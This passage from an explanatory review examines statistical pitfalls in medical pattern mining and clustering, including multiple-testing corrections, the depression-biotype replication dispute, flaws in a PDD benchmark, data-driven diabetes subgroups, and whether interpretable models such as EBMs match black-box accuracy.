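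A less demanding goal is to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of false patterns among those declared significant. The usual method, which Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995, starts by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest. Suppose they are 0.1%, 0.8%, 1.9%, 3.5% and 30%. For a false discovery rate of 5%, the limits for the five positions are 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The method finds the last p-value within its limit, here 3.5%, and accepts that pattern and all those with smaller p-values, four in total. The Bonferroni correction would use a limit of 1% for all five and accept two.

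Allowing 5% of the listed patterns to be false suits a safety team that has time to follow up some false leads, but the 5% applies to the whole list. Suppose a list has 100 patterns and five are false. Doctors already know 80 of them, such as the link between digoxin and atrial fibrillation. The five false patterns are probably all among the other 20, which would make a quarter of the new patterns false. Anyone interested mainly in the new patterns therefore needs a stricter threshold or a second test.

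### Skipping tests that can't succeed

Some patterns are too rare to reach significance whatever the data show, and a method known as Tarone's correction leaves them out of the count. Suppose researchers want to know which combinations of drugs are linked to finding B, which 400 of the 10,000 patients have. If only three patients take a certain combination, the strongest possible result is that all three have the finding. The probability of that by chance is:

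(400 × 399 × 398) / (10,000 × 9,999 × 9,998) ≈ 1 in 16,000

For a combination that four patients take, the smallest possible p-value is about 1 in 400,000.

Suppose that a million drug combinations occur in at least one patient but only 10,000 occur in four or more. A Bonferroni correction would divide 5% by a million, giving a threshold of 1 in 20 million. Dividing by 10,000 instead gives a threshold of 1 in 200,000, which is 100 times less strict. Combinations with three patients or fewer can't reach this threshold, so they can't produce false alarms and don't need to be counted in the correction. The family-wise error rate is therefore still at most 5%. Researchers must choose the minimum of four patients based only on how often the combinations occur, without looking at who has finding B.

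Yoshizoe, Terada and Tsuda (2015), in *Redesigning pattern mining algorithms for supercomputers*, explain how the program LAMP automatically finds the right minimum number of patients a pattern must apply to. As the minimum rises, fewer patterns remain and the significance threshold becomes less strict, until the rarest remaining patterns can pass it. LAMP counts only closed patterns, since sets of facts that apply to exactly the same patients have identical p-values.

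*Elucidation of the Strongest Predictors of Cardiovascular Events* describes using LAMP to search every combination of clinical factors for links to later cardiovascular events in patients with heart failure. LAMP needs a yes/no outcome like this one, so it doesn't directly fit an unsupervised search. It also doesn't account for the overlap between the patterns it tests.

### Shuffling and splitting the data

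Permutation testing accounts for the overlap between patterns. Researchers shuffle the outcome among the patients, which breaks any real link to the patterns but leaves the patterns intact. They then repeat the whole search and record the smallest p-value. After many shuffles, they set the threshold so that only 5% of the shuffled searches produce a pattern that passes. Patterns that describe almost the same patients get similar p-values in each shuffle, so the threshold is no stricter than necessary.

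The drawback is computing time, because Llinares López and colleagues report that reliable results require about 1,000 to 10,000 shuffles. An earlier program saved time by storing which records contained each pattern, but for many databases these lists would not fit in 512 gigabytes of memory. Their program avoids both the repeated searches and the stored lists, and runs up to a thousand times faster.

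Researchers can test an unsupervised search by shuffling each column of the table separately, since there is no outcome to shuffle. Each fact remains as common as before, but any link between facts is now due to chance. Running all of PDD, including its later steps, on a few hundred shuffled tables would show how many patterns it returns by chance.

A simple shuffling test counts every row as separate evidence. In the Strasbourg data, each row was a hospital stay, so one patient who had five stays with the same drug and diagnosis would count as five separate cases.

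Researchers can also search for patterns in one half of the patients and test them in the other half. If a search through 19,900 pairs produces 100 promising ones, the tests in the second half need a correction for only 100 comparisons, which lowers the cut-off for the residual from 4.7 to about 3.5. This works even when researchers don't know how many patterns they considered, for example because they tried several ways of dividing laboratory values into ranges and kept the best one.

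Splitting the data weakens the evidence because each half contains only half the patients. A link that would have an average residual of 5 in the full data would average only about 3.5 in each half. It would have to stand out in the first half and then pass the test in the second, so it might well be easier to detect with a Bonferroni correction on all the data. All of a patient's stays also have to be in the same half to keep the halves separate. Both halves usually come from the same hospital, so the test guards against chance findings but doesn't show whether the pattern holds elsewhere.

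### Patterns that restate a simpler one

A pattern can pass all of these tests and still add nothing to what a shorter pattern shows. The earlier triple of drug A, finding B and fact C passed only because A and B are linked, and in a large enough database it would pass any correction.

The solution is to compare the longer rule with the shorter one. Of the 500 patients on drug A, 50 have fact C:

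| Patients on drug A | Finding B | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **With fact C** | 6 | 50 | 12% |
| **Without fact C** | 54 | 450 | 12% |

If B is as common in patients with both A and C as in all patients with A, the rule "A and C → B" is no better than "A → B" and researchers can drop it. Hämäläinen and Webb describe this comparison as testing the improvement of one rule over another. A longer rule has to improve on every simpler version of itself, so "A and C → B" must also be better than "C → B".

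Now suppose that 12 of the 50 patients with fact C had finding B, compared with 48 of the other 450. The shares would be 24% and 11%, and the residual would be about 2.8. That would pass a single test but not one corrected for multiple testing, so researchers would drop the rule even though fact C might double the risk. These tests shorten the list but also discard some real combinations, especially rare ones.

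The "non-redundant" rules in the Strasbourg study had not passed a test like this. The study's algorithm removes only rules whose information can be recovered from other rules, so a rule with a useless third fact can stay on the list.

### When everything is significant

Small databases hide real patterns, while very large ones can make weak patterns look statistically significant. Hämäläinen and Webb give a formula for the chi-squared statistic, another standard test of association, that multiplies the gap between observed and expected shares by the number of records, so doubling the records doubles the statistic even if every percentage stays the same. The adjusted residual grows with the square root of the number of records, so 100 times as many patients make it ten times as large.

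Compare drug A with an invented drug D in a database of 100 million patients, which is smaller than the one behind Curiosity.

| | Drug A | Drug D |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients in the database** | 10,000 | 100 million |
| **Patients on the drug** | 500 | 5 million |
| **Finding B in patients on the drug** | 12% | 4.1% |
| **Finding B in other patients** | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| **Adjusted residual** | 9.4 | 11.1 |
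| **Extra cases per 1,000 patients on the drug** | 84 | 1 |
| **95% interval for extra cases** | 55 to 113 | 0.8 to 1.2 |

A list sorted by residual or p-value would put drug D first, although drug A has 84 times as many extra cases per 1,000 patients. No correction for multiple testing would change this, because the difference for drug D is very small but still too large to attribute to chance. In a database of 10,000 patients, the same difference would give a residual of about 0.1.

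Researchers should therefore report the size of each difference and an interval around it, as in the last two rows. The interval shows how precise the estimate is, and a doctor can judge whether even a difference at the upper end of the interval would matter. One extra case of mild rash per 1,000 patients might not matter, but one extra case of liver failure per 1,000 could be a good reason to stop using a drug.

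Selecting links by a cut-off also makes their effects look larger than they are. The real link with an average residual of 3 passes a cut-off of 4.7 only when chance makes it look at least 1.5 times as strong as it is. Researchers who report effect sizes from the same patients they searched will therefore tend to exaggerate them. The held-back half of the data gives a fairer estimate.

### Do the groups exist?

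Most clustering programs divide patients into groups whether or not the data contain any, and the groups can look convincing. The best-known dispute about this in psychiatry concerns subtypes of depression.

In *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016) scanned the brains of patients at rest and measured how closely the activity in 258 regions rose and fell together, which gave about 33,000 connections per patient. In 220 patients whose depression had not responded to at least two drugs, the team selected the connections that correlated with at least one of 17 symptoms. It then used canonical correlation analysis, which looks for a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate as strongly as possible. The first two pairs of sums had correlations above 0.9, with one pair related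 mostly to loss of pleasure and the other to anxiety.

The researchers plotted each patient by the two brain scores, and a clustering program divided the patients into four groups. They chose four partly because it gave the highest ratio of variation between groups to variation within them.

The four groups seemed useful. Among 124 patients who received magnetic stimulation of the brain, 82.5% of those in the first group improved, compared with 25% in the second, 61% in the third and 29.6% in the fourth. When 50 patients had a second scan several weeks later, 90% were in the same group as before. Drysdale and colleagues nevertheless called the four groups an initial solution and asked for replication.

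In *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* (2019), Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues followed nearly the same steps with 187 Dutch patients who had depression, anxiety or both. They selected 150 connections and got higher correlations, 0.99 and 0.97. The standard test gave a p-value below 0.0001.

That test does not account for the earlier step, in which the researchers picked 150 of more than 37,000 connections because they correlated with symptoms in the same patients. Dinga and colleagues therefore shuffled the symptoms among the patients 1,999 times and repeated both the selection and the analysis each time. Correlations as high as 0.99 were common in the shuffled data, and the p-value was 0.64. With 150 connections and 17 symptoms for 187 patients, the analysis has enough adjustable weights to fit almost anything. When the team applied the weights to held-out patients, the average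 correlations fell to 0.07 and −0.07.

Dinga and colleagues then tested the clusters. Three groups seemed to fit their data best, with an average silhouette of 0.34. The silhouette compares a patient's distance to their own group with the distance to the nearest other group. It runs from −1 to 1, and values near 0 mean that the groups barely separate. The team also generated artificial patients from a single bell-shaped distribution with no groups and ran the same clustering program on them. Silhouettes of 0.34 or more were not unusual in the artificial data (p = 0.19). The real data's value on the ratio of variation that Drysdale and colleagues had used was not unusual either (p = 0.45). Repeating the whole procedure with a single patient left out moved patients between groups.

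The original groups may still be real. The Dutch patients were less ill, 18% were in remission when scanned, and they filled in a different questionnaire. Dinga and colleagues say that their study is not a direct replication. Their strongest point is that a high correlation and a "best" number of groups can both appear even when the data contain no real pattern.

The original study does have better evidence that the brain scores carry some information. Drysdale and colleagues left some patients out of the clustering, then assigned them to the four groups. These patients' symptoms resembled those of their group's original members. Dinga and colleagues accept that this would not happen if brain connections and symptoms were unrelated.

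But neither this result nor the response to magnetic stimulation shows that there are four separate types of depression. If the chance of improvement changes gradually across the chart, any way of cutting the chart into four will produce groups with different rates. Dinga and colleagues argue that doctors would then do better to use the scores themselves. If doctors used groups instead, a small change in a patient's score could move them into another group and change their predicted chance of responding from 80% to 20%.

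Later studies have adopted these tests. *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used 41 brain measures to divide 801 patients with depression and anxiety into six groups. The researchers chose the measures on theoretical grounds, which avoids picking the best of 33,000 connections. The result passed the test against data with no groups (p = 0.016). When the researchers left out a fifth of the patients and repeated the clustering, the new groups agreed only moderately with the old ones, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

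The average silhouette for the six groups was only 0.065, so most patients were almost as close to another group as to their own. Like the result for drug D, this separation seems unlikely to be due to chance but very small. *Inflammation and cognition in severe mental illness* reports a clearer separation, with two groups, a silhouette of 0.37 and a p-value of 0.03, although silhouettes are hard to compare between a study with 41 measures and one with two.

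Passing this test shows that the patients don't form one bell-shaped cloud. A lopsided cloud with no gaps could also pass, so the test doesn't quite establish that groups exist, either. It also doesn't settle how many groups there are. In the data Tozzi and colleagues used, every solution with five or more groups passed, and they chose six partly because one of the groups matched a type of brain dysfunction they had predicted.

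## How well do patterns found without an outcome predict one?

Even a real pattern may not help much in predicting a patient's outcome. Methods that ignore the outcome usually predict it less accurately than methods that use it, but the size of the loss is hard to measure fairly. The main published comparison for PDD has flaws that favour PDD on one measure and competing methods on another. The evidence on diabetes is better, because researchers have compared how well patient groups and simple formulas predict outcomes in the same patients.

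### Why ignoring the outcome costs accuracy

An unsupervised search finds the strongest patterns in the records, which may be unrelated to the outcome. In the earlier example, the clustering program grouped patients by diabetes and split up those with a rare tumour. If the outcome is death from the tumour, and the tumour is equally common in both groups, knowing a patient's group doesn't help predict it, and the AUC is 0.5. A supervised model could use only the few items in the record that the tumour affects.

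Grouping patients also discards detail, because everyone in a group gets the same predicted risk. A program that puts everyone over 65 in one group can't rank a 90-year-old above a 66-year-old.

Researchers still need some known outcomes to turn groups of patients into predictions, for example by calculating the death rate in each group. But the program has already formed the groups by then, so the outcomes can't influence them.

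The loss in accuracy can disappear when few patients have a known outcome. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 records, but specialists have confirmed the diagnosis in only 50. A supervised model with hundreds of weights could fit those 50 patients perfectly and then fail on new ones. An unsupervised program can group all 50,000 records, and researchers then need the 50 diagnoses only to work out which groups correspond to the disease. This works if the disease is one of the main differences between patients.

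Ignoring the outcome can also help when the labels are wrong. If coders often bill one type of diabetes as another, a supervised model will learn to repeat the mistake, while an unsupervised search won't. However, researchers who test both methods against the same codes will count the supervised model's repeated mistakes as correct.

The evidence is less clear for rare outcomes. Chan, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Imbalanced target prediction with pattern discovery on clinical data repositories*, point out that decision trees and logistic regression (a formula that adds up weighted risk factors) optimize overall accuracy and can miss an outcome that few patients have. But ordinary rule mining can miss rare outcomes too, because it discards patterns that fall below a set frequency, called the minimum support.

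The team solved this by using the outcome to search for readable patterns. Its program looks for a short list of facts about patients and flags anyone who has enough of them, such as at least two out of three. It chooses the list that best balances the share of deaths it catches against the share of survivors it leaves unflagged. In two datasets, where 14.9% and 9.1% of patients died, this method did better on held-out patients than logistic regression, a decision tree and another simple method.

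### PDD against neural networks

In their 2025 benchmark, Zhou and colleagues tested how well PDD could match hospital discharge summaries to diagnosis codes. They used about 52,000 summaries from MIMIC-IV, each with one of ten common codes. Type 2 diabetes accounted for 24.1% of the summaries and unspecified anaemia for 3.3%.

The team turned the text into three numerical datasets. One had 50 topics, another had weights for 250 single words, and the third had weights for a mix of 250 single words and word pairs. They used 70% of the summaries for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

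The paper describes seven comparison models: five neural networks, a support vector machine (which looks for the boundary that best separates two classes) and a random forest (which combines many decision trees). It gives results for six, omitting the simplest recurrent network. The table shows PDD's scores and the highest score among those six on each measure. The AUC and balanced accuracy are averages over the ten codes.

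| | Topics | Single words | Words and word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AUC: PDD** | 0.689 | 0.825 | 0.909 |
| **AUC: best rival** | 0.793 | 0.956 | 0.948 |
| **Balanced accuracy: PDD** | 0.447 | 0.679 | 0.841 |
| **Balanced accuracy: best rival** | 0.289 | 0.604 | 0.603 |
| **Plain accuracy: PDD** | 0.358 | 0.738 | 0.802 |
| **Plain accuracy: best rival** | 0.373 | 0.743 | 0.739 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that PDD performs comparably to supervised deep learning despite being unsupervised. But PDD scored much lower on AUC and much higher on balanced accuracy.

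### How ranking and classification can disagree

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, while accuracy also depends on the cut-off for diagnosis. Suppose a model gives every patient with anaemia a 40% chance of having it and everyone else a 10% chance. The ranking is perfect, so the AUC is 1. But with a cut-off of 50%, the model diagnoses no one, and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Lowering the cut-off to 20% would raise balanced accuracy to 100% without any change to the model.

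A similar problem arises with ten codes. A network normally picks the code with the highest probability, which favours common codes. If it gives a summary a 50% chance of being about diabetes and a 30% chance of being about anaemia, it will pick diabetes. To do well on balanced accuracy, it should first divide each probability by how common the code is. That gives 50 / 24.1 = 2.1 for diabetes and 30 / 3.3 = 9.1 for anaemia, so it should pick anaemia.

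Zhou and colleagues didn't adjust the training data for the uneven numbers of each code. When a reviewer raised the issue, they replied that PDD is designed to handle imbalanced data and that they had left the other models' data alone for consistency. This is a reasonable way to test how the models behave without adjustment, but it doesn't reliably show how much each model learned about the rare codes, because a standard correction for the imbalance might remove much of the gap.

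In an earlier study, balancing the training data removed PDD's advantage over logistic regression. Zhou and Wong (2021), in *Explanation and prediction of clinical data with imbalanced class distribution*, used the records of 470 lung cancer patients who had surgery, 70 of whom died. Logistic regression had a balanced accuracy of 0.50, the same as guessing, compared with 0.62 for PDD. The researchers then copied records of patients who had died until the training data had equal numbers of deaths and survivors. After this change, both methods scored 0.61.

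PDD still led on the F1 score after the adjustment, with 0.37 compared with 0.31 for logistic regression. The F1 score combines the share of deaths a model identifies with the share of its predicted deaths that are correct. But this version of PDD was supervised, because it looked for patterns linked to death in the training data, so its results don't show how well an unsupervised search can predict death.

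The AUC comparison in the 2025 benchmark has a flaw too, and this one hurts PDD. Zhou and colleagues also report a pooled AUC, which treats every pairing of a summary with a code as a separate yes-or-no question. With word pairs, PDD chose the right code for 80.2% of summaries. It chose a wrong one for the other 19.8%, and each summary has nine wrong codes, so PDD correctly rejected 100% − 19.8% / 9 = 97.8% of the wrong pairings. If PDD gives only yes-or-no answers, its AUC is the average of these two figures:

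(80.2% + 97.8%) / 2 = 89.0%

The paper reports exactly 0.890. The same calculation matches PDD's reported pooled AUC on the other two datasets to within 0.001, so the team appears to have calculated PDD's AUC from its final classifications but the networks' from probabilities.

On single words, PDD and one of the networks both chose the right code for 73.8% of summaries, but PDD's pooled AUC was 0.855 and the network's was 0.963. The network would have had the same pooled AUC as PDD if the researchers had scored only its final choices. PDD might have scored higher if they had ranked summaries by, for example, how many of a code's patterns each one matched. So the gap between 0.825 and 0.956 doesn't measure what PDD loses by ignoring the outcome.

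### Had PDD already seen the answers?

Zhou and colleagues don't say whether PDD's scores come from the 20% of summaries set aside for testing. The 2023 paper on PDD calls cross-validation unnecessary, so the team may have scored PDD on the same records it used to find its patterns.

Testing PDD on records it had already analysed may have substantially raised its measured accuracy on the lung surgery data. Wong and colleagues report that PDD correctly classified 95.25% of the survivors and 68.57% of the patients who died, a balanced accuracy of 82%. Zhou and Wong had used cross-validation on the same dataset two years earlier and got 62%. The reuse of records may not explain the whole 20-point difference, because the software had changed in between and the two studies may not have used the same measurements.

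Another problem is that the diagnosis codes seem to have been in the table that PDD searched. They appear in the patterns that Zhou and colleagues print. The pattern that linked "brief" and "found" to high blood fats, for example, includes the billing code itself. Zhou and colleagues also say that PDD groups similar codes together, and Wong and colleagues describe running PDD on data with and without labels. The researchers could instead have attached the codes after the search.

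If so, the outcome guided the search and PDD was not unsupervised in this test. The problem could be worse if PDD also used the codes to match summaries to patterns, since a summary coded as diabetes can't match a pattern that includes the code for anaemia. PDD made too many mistakes to have simply read off the answers, but if it used the codes of the test summaries to build its patterns, it had an advantage over the other models.

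Including word pairs raised PDD's balanced accuracy by 16 points, the support vector machine's by 8 and the random forest's by 3, but the two best networks gained nothing. Both word datasets had 250 features, so the pairs replaced some single words. Another network rose from 0.100 to 0.575, but only because its training on single words had evidently failed, since a program that chooses the same code every time scores 0.100. The AUCs of the other five rivals fell slightly, which suggests that the word pairs didn't contain much extra information about the diagnoses.

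Zhou and colleagues say that word pairs capture more of the context. Pairs may also suit PDD in particular, because whenever a pair occurs, so do the words in it, which gives PDD many strong links to build on. But more links also produce more patterns, which makes it easier to fit the peculiarities of the records being searched.

A balanced accuracy of 84.1% is surprisingly high for these ten codes. Two are for hepatitis C, one chronic and one unspecified, and two more are for closely related disorders of blood fats. A program that identified the other six codes perfectly but chose at random within each of these pairs would score 80%. PDD must therefore have separated some of these near-duplicates, perhaps by using words such as "chronic", though the networks had the same words and scored 60%.

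Researchers could easily check whether PDD's result holds by letting PDD search only the training summaries, removing the codes from the test summaries and then scoring its choices. They should also adjust the comparison models for rare codes and compute every AUC from graded scores.

### Changing the labels to fit the patterns

In the 2023 paper, PDD's accuracy on the heart disease data rises from 94.81% to 100% after it "readjusts" some of the patients' diagnoses. PDD counts how many of each patient's patterns are typical of people with heart disease and how many are typical of people without it. If none fit the recorded diagnosis and at least one fits the opposite, PDD treats the diagnosis as a mistake and changes it. For example, one patient recorded as not having heart disease had a single pattern typical of people with it and none typical of people without it, so PDD moved them to the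 heart disease group.

The original accuracy of 94.81% means that PDD agreed with the records for 256 of the 270 patients. After the changes, Wong and colleagues count all 270 as correct. This is circular, because they use the patterns to decide which diagnoses are wrong and then use the new diagnoses to grade the patterns.

Any method could reach 100% accuracy in this way. A program that labelled everyone healthy would be right about the 150 patients without heart disease, or 56%, and would reach 100% if the other 120 diagnoses were then treated as mistakes. PDD's rule is much stricter, but oddly, its errors are more likely to be counted as corrections when all of a patient's patterns point to the wrong diagnosis than when the patterns are mixed.

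Wong and colleagues justify changing labels by arguing that perfect labels are unrealistic in healthcare data and that a mislabelled patient will have the patterns of the true class. PDD searches the data with and without the labels, and the search without labels can't reproduce labelling errors. The rules still give the most weight to the recorded diagnosis unless PDD finds a conflict.

This is a good reason to use PDD to choose which records a doctor should check, but not to count the changes as correct before anyone has checked them. Cardiologists could review the 14 patients along with some others, without knowing which PDD had flagged. Researchers could also change some diagnoses on purpose and see whether PDD finds the altered ones.

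The results before readjustment are more useful because they cover searches both with and without the diagnoses. With the diagnoses, PDD classified 94.81% of the heart patients correctly. When it grouped the patients without using the diagnoses, 80.00% ended up in a group where most patients shared their diagnosis. Wong and colleagues accept that the diagnoses contributed significantly to the better result. In the breast cancer data, however, PDD scored 95.42% with the diagnoses and 97.29% without them, probably because malignant and benign samples differ on most of the measurements, so the strongest pattern in the data is the one that separates them. Without results from held-out patients, we can't tell how much of the 15-point gap in the heart data would remain in new patients.

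### Five types of diabetes

Researchers have tested unsupervised groups much more thoroughly in diabetes. *Novel subgroups of adult-onset diabetes and their association with outcomes* (Ahlqvist, Storm and colleagues, 2018) grouped 8,980 newly diagnosed adults in southern Sweden using six facts about each patient: age at diagnosis, body mass index (BMI), HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar), estimates of insulin production and insulin resistance, and the presence of antibodies typical of autoimmune diabetes.

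The researchers put the patients with antibodies in one group and used k-means to divide the rest. This algorithm starts with four centres, assigns each patient to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its patients and repeats until the groups stop changing.

| Group | Share of patients | Main features |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe autoimmune** | 6.4% | Antibodies, early onset, little insulin |
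| **Severe insulin-deficient** | 17.5% | Similar, but without antibodies |
| **Severe insulin-resistant** | 15.3% | High BMI, strong insulin resistance |
| **Mild obesity-related** | 21.6% | High BMI, little insulin resistance |
| **Mild age-related** | 39.1% | Older, with mild disease |

Similar groups appeared in three other sets of patients from Sweden and Finland. The groups also differed in outcomes that the clustering hadn't used. After adjustment for age and sex, people in the insulin-resistant group were more than three times as likely as those in the age-related group to develop moderately severe kidney disease. The insulin-deficient group had the most eye damage. Ahlqvist and colleagues hoped the groups would eventually help doctors choose treatments, but said they couldn't claim that the groups had different causes or were the best way to classify diabetes.

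*Disease progression and treatment response in data-driven subgroups of type 2 diabetes* (Dennis, Shields and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the groups predict better than the data used to form them. It used two randomized drug trials. In ADOPT, 4,351 newly diagnosed patients took metformin, a sulfonylurea or a thiazolidinedione for up to five years. RECORD compared the same types of drugs in 4,447 people who had had diabetes for seven years on average.

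Dennis and colleagues repeated the clustering in ADOPT and found similar groups. They then compared the groups with a few ordinary measurements. Concordance works like AUC but also accounts for how soon each patient has the outcome.

| Outcome in ADOPT | Five groups | Simple measurements |
|---|---|---|
| **Rise in blood sugar (variation explained)** | 8% | 9%, from age at diagnosis |
| **Kidney disease (concordance)** | 0.58 | 0.90, from initial kidney function |
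| **Protein in the urine (concordance)** | 0.52 | 0.74, from initial urine protein |
| **Response to each drug (variation explained)** | 15–20% | 32–35%, from sex, age, BMI and HbA1c |

The kidney comparison makes clustering look weaker than it is. Kidney function wasn't one of the six variables used to form the groups, but the study defined kidney disease as a fall below a fixed level of kidney function, so patients who started just above that level were at greater risk. Starting kidney function also helps explain the earlier kidney result. In ADOPT, the groups with the most new kidney disease had the lowest kidney function at the start, and the researchers found no evidence of a difference between the groups after adjusting for this.

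The treatment comparison is fairer because the groups were also defined using all four measurements. Patients in the insulin-resistant group did best on a thiazolidinedione, and those in the age-related group did best on a sulfonylurea. Dennis and colleagues used the ADOPT results to recommend drugs for the patients in RECORD, once by group and once with a formula based on the four measurements. Because RECORD assigned drugs at random, some patients happened to receive the recommended drug, or one nearly as good, and others did not.

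When the researchers chose drugs by group, patients on a recommended drug had an average HbA1c 1.8 mmol/mol lower over three years than patients who weren't. When they used the formula, the difference was 3.9 mmol/mol. Both benefits are modest relative to the treatment goal of 52 mmol/mol that Ahlqvist and colleagues used. The trials didn't include several newer types of diabetes drugs, for which the groups might be more or less useful.

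*Comparison between data-driven clusters and models based on clinical features* (Lugner, Gudbjörnsdottir and colleagues, 2021) makes an even closer comparison, because its groups and formulas used the same nine measurements. The study covered 114,231 Swedes with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes. Four groups predicted death with a concordance of 0.66, and a standard formula reached 0.77. The figures were the same for heart attacks, strokes and related events. Using seven groups didn't improve the prediction of death and raised the concordance for these events only to 0.68. A formula that allowed for curved relationships reached 0.78.

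The standard formula is also readable, because it gives each measurement a weight and a doctor can see how much each one contributes. The gap of 0.11 therefore isn't due to readability. Predictions become less accurate when researchers replace nine measurements with one group label that they chose without looking at the outcome. The study doesn't show how much of the loss comes from ignoring the outcome and how much from treating everyone in a group alike.

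Lugner and colleagues also found no clear evidence of separate groups. As they increased the number of groups, the fit improved much as it did in artificial data with only one group. The successful replications are consistent with this finding, because age, BMI and blood sugar are related in similar ways in many populations, so the same program will tend to divide those populations similarly.

Later research has mostly confirmed both findings. *Precision subclassification of type 2 diabetes* (2023), a systematic review, counted 22 studies that had replicated the four antibody-negative groups and 12 that had confirmed links to outcomes. But in *Assessing reproducibility and utility of clustering of patients with type 2 diabetes* (2021), which used trial patients who also had cardiovascular disease, the groups predicted further cardiovascular events or worsening kidney disease no better than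 conventional risk scores. *Appraisal of Clinical Explanatory Variables in Subtyping of Type 2 Diabetes* (2025) found that the severe groups were reproducible but the mild ones overlapped and were less stable. The choice of measurements also affects which groups are found. *Clinical use of polygenic scores in type 2 diabetes* (2025) describes an Indian study that added other variables and found two of the Swedish groups and two new ones.

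Some researchers still want to use the groups to guide treatment, as *New approach to optimize therapy in type 2 diabetes mellitus* (2025) proposes. The German Diabetes Center has built an online calculator that assigns patients to them. But in *A web-based application for diabetes subtyping* (2025), the calculator's developers, Mori, Prystupa and colleagues, note that guidelines don't yet recommend the groups and that prediction models should use the original measurements. They think the groups can help doctors discuss what may be going wrong in a patient's body, and help researchers study the differences. Some genetic evidence supports this use. Ahlqvist and colleagues found that a gene variant linked to type 2 diabetes was more common in three of the four groups without antibodies than in people without diabetes, but not in the fourth, the insulin-resistant group.

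Groups may also improve a prediction when added to the usual risk factors instead of replacing them. *Clustering-derived clinical subtypes and outcomes of chronic kidney disease* (2026) divided patients with diabetes and kidney disease into three groups. Adding these groups to existing risk models helped distinguish higher-risk patients from lower-risk ones. A group can sometimes capture a combination of facts that a simple formula misses. The paper still advises against using the groups directly at the bedside.

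## How much accuracy does a black box add over an interpretable model?

Measuring how much accuracy readability gives up requires a readable model and a black box, both trained on the same outcomes. The diabetes comparison didn't measure this, because the formula that predicted outcomes better than the diabetes groups was also readable. In a large health survey, the best readable model came within 0.001 of the highest AUC. Black boxes seem to have a bigger advantage on long medical histories, although researchers have rarely tested them there against a strong readable model.

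### How an explainable boosting machine works

Logistic regression, the most common readable model, gives each measurement a single weight. Each extra point of BMI then changes the score by the same amount, so the model can't represent a higher risk for both very thin and very heavy people. A generalized additive model can, because it replaces each weight with a curve. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes linear models as a special case of generalized additive models, and points cards as a special case of linear models.

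An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a generalized additive model that builds its curves from small decision trees. It starts by predicting the same risk for everyone, then fits a tiny tree that uses only age to correct some of the errors, for example by raising the scores of people over 60 and lowering everyone else's. The next tree uses only BMI, and the next only smoking. The program cycles through the variables many times, making a small correction at each step. Adding up all the age trees gives one curve for age, and every other variable gets its own curve. The program can also add a term for a pair of variables, such as age and smoking, if their combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects.

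To make a prediction, the model takes one value from each curve and adds them up. In an invented example:

| Part of the score | Value |
|---|---|
| **Starting value** | −3.0 |
| **Age: 72** | +1.1 |
| **Smoker: yes** | +0.5 |
| **BMI: 24** | −0.2 |
| **Total** | −1.6 |

The predicted risk is 1 / (1 + e^1.6), or about 17%. Without the 0.5 for smoking, it would be 11%. A doctor can see how much each fact contributed and check whether the whole age curve makes medical sense.

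XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, which are popular black boxes, also add up small trees. But each of their trees can combine several facts, so no manageable set of charts can reproduce their predictions. An EBM can't represent a risk that appears only when three or more facts occur together. If such combinations matter, the black boxes should predict better.

EBMs are harder to read than a points card. A model with 37 inputs has at least 37 curves, and nobody could add up their values at the bedside without a computer. It can also be hard to tell which bumps in a curve are real. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (Fang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the usual way to measure this uncertainty, refitting the model on many resamples of the data, takes a lot of computing, and proposes a faster method.

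### Why a simple model might be as accurate as any other

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, urges people to build readable models instead of explaining opaque ones. In the journal version, Rudin calls it "a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability", which still allows for black boxes that are more accurate on some problems. In a 2020 talk, Rudin went further and said that readable models don't seem to lose accuracy in high-stakes decisions. They may even gain some, because people who understand a model can find and fix its mistakes.

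Rudin's main reason is that many different models often predict about equally well. The professional analytics society INFORMS (2026) reports that Rudin calls this the "Rashomon Effect" and builds on an idea from the statistician Leo Breiman.

The Rashomon set contains every model whose loss, or average error, is within a small margin of the best model's:

R(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε}

Here F is the collection of models under consideration, L is the loss, f* is the best model and ε is the margin. If the best model has a loss of 0.200 and the margin is 0.005, every model with a loss of 0.205 or less is in the set.

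Health outcomes depend on many things that nobody records, such as what a patient eats or whether they take their pills. This limits how well any model can predict, and many models may get close to the limit. The more models that do, the better the chance that one of them is simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs that, in specific cases, noisy data tend to produce large Rashomon sets, which are sets of models with nearly the best accuracy. It also cites work showing that large Rashomon sets tend to go with simple, accurate models. It concludes that there is no trade-off between accuracy and interpretability "in many domains", and the experiments it cites for this conclusion use tabular data.

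But a large Rashomon set doesn't guarantee that a readable model exists. Training the same neural network a thousand times from different random starting points could produce a thousand models with nearly the same loss, none of them readable. The result also depends on the margin, since a wide enough one would let almost any model into the set. And the argument assumes that the simple model can use the same information as the complex one, which isn't true when comparing a points card with 15 facts to a network that uses ten years of records.

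### A survey in which the choice of model hardly mattered

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten types of model on data from 442,067 people who answered a US health survey in 2022. Of these people, 5.68% said they had been diagnosed with a heart attack at some point, and the models were used to identify them from their other answers. The table shows the AUCs of five of the models.

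| Model | Readable? | All 39 answers | Two answers removed | Only 15 basic answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | Yes | 0.8911 | 0.8405 | 0.8192 |
| **EBM** | Yes | 0.8927 | 0.8430 | 0.8225 |
| **XGBoost** | No | 0.8930 | 0.8430 | 0.8223 |
| **CatBoost** | No | 0.8933 | 0.8439 | 0.8224 |
| **TabICL** | No | 0.8933 | 0.8440 | 0.8222 |

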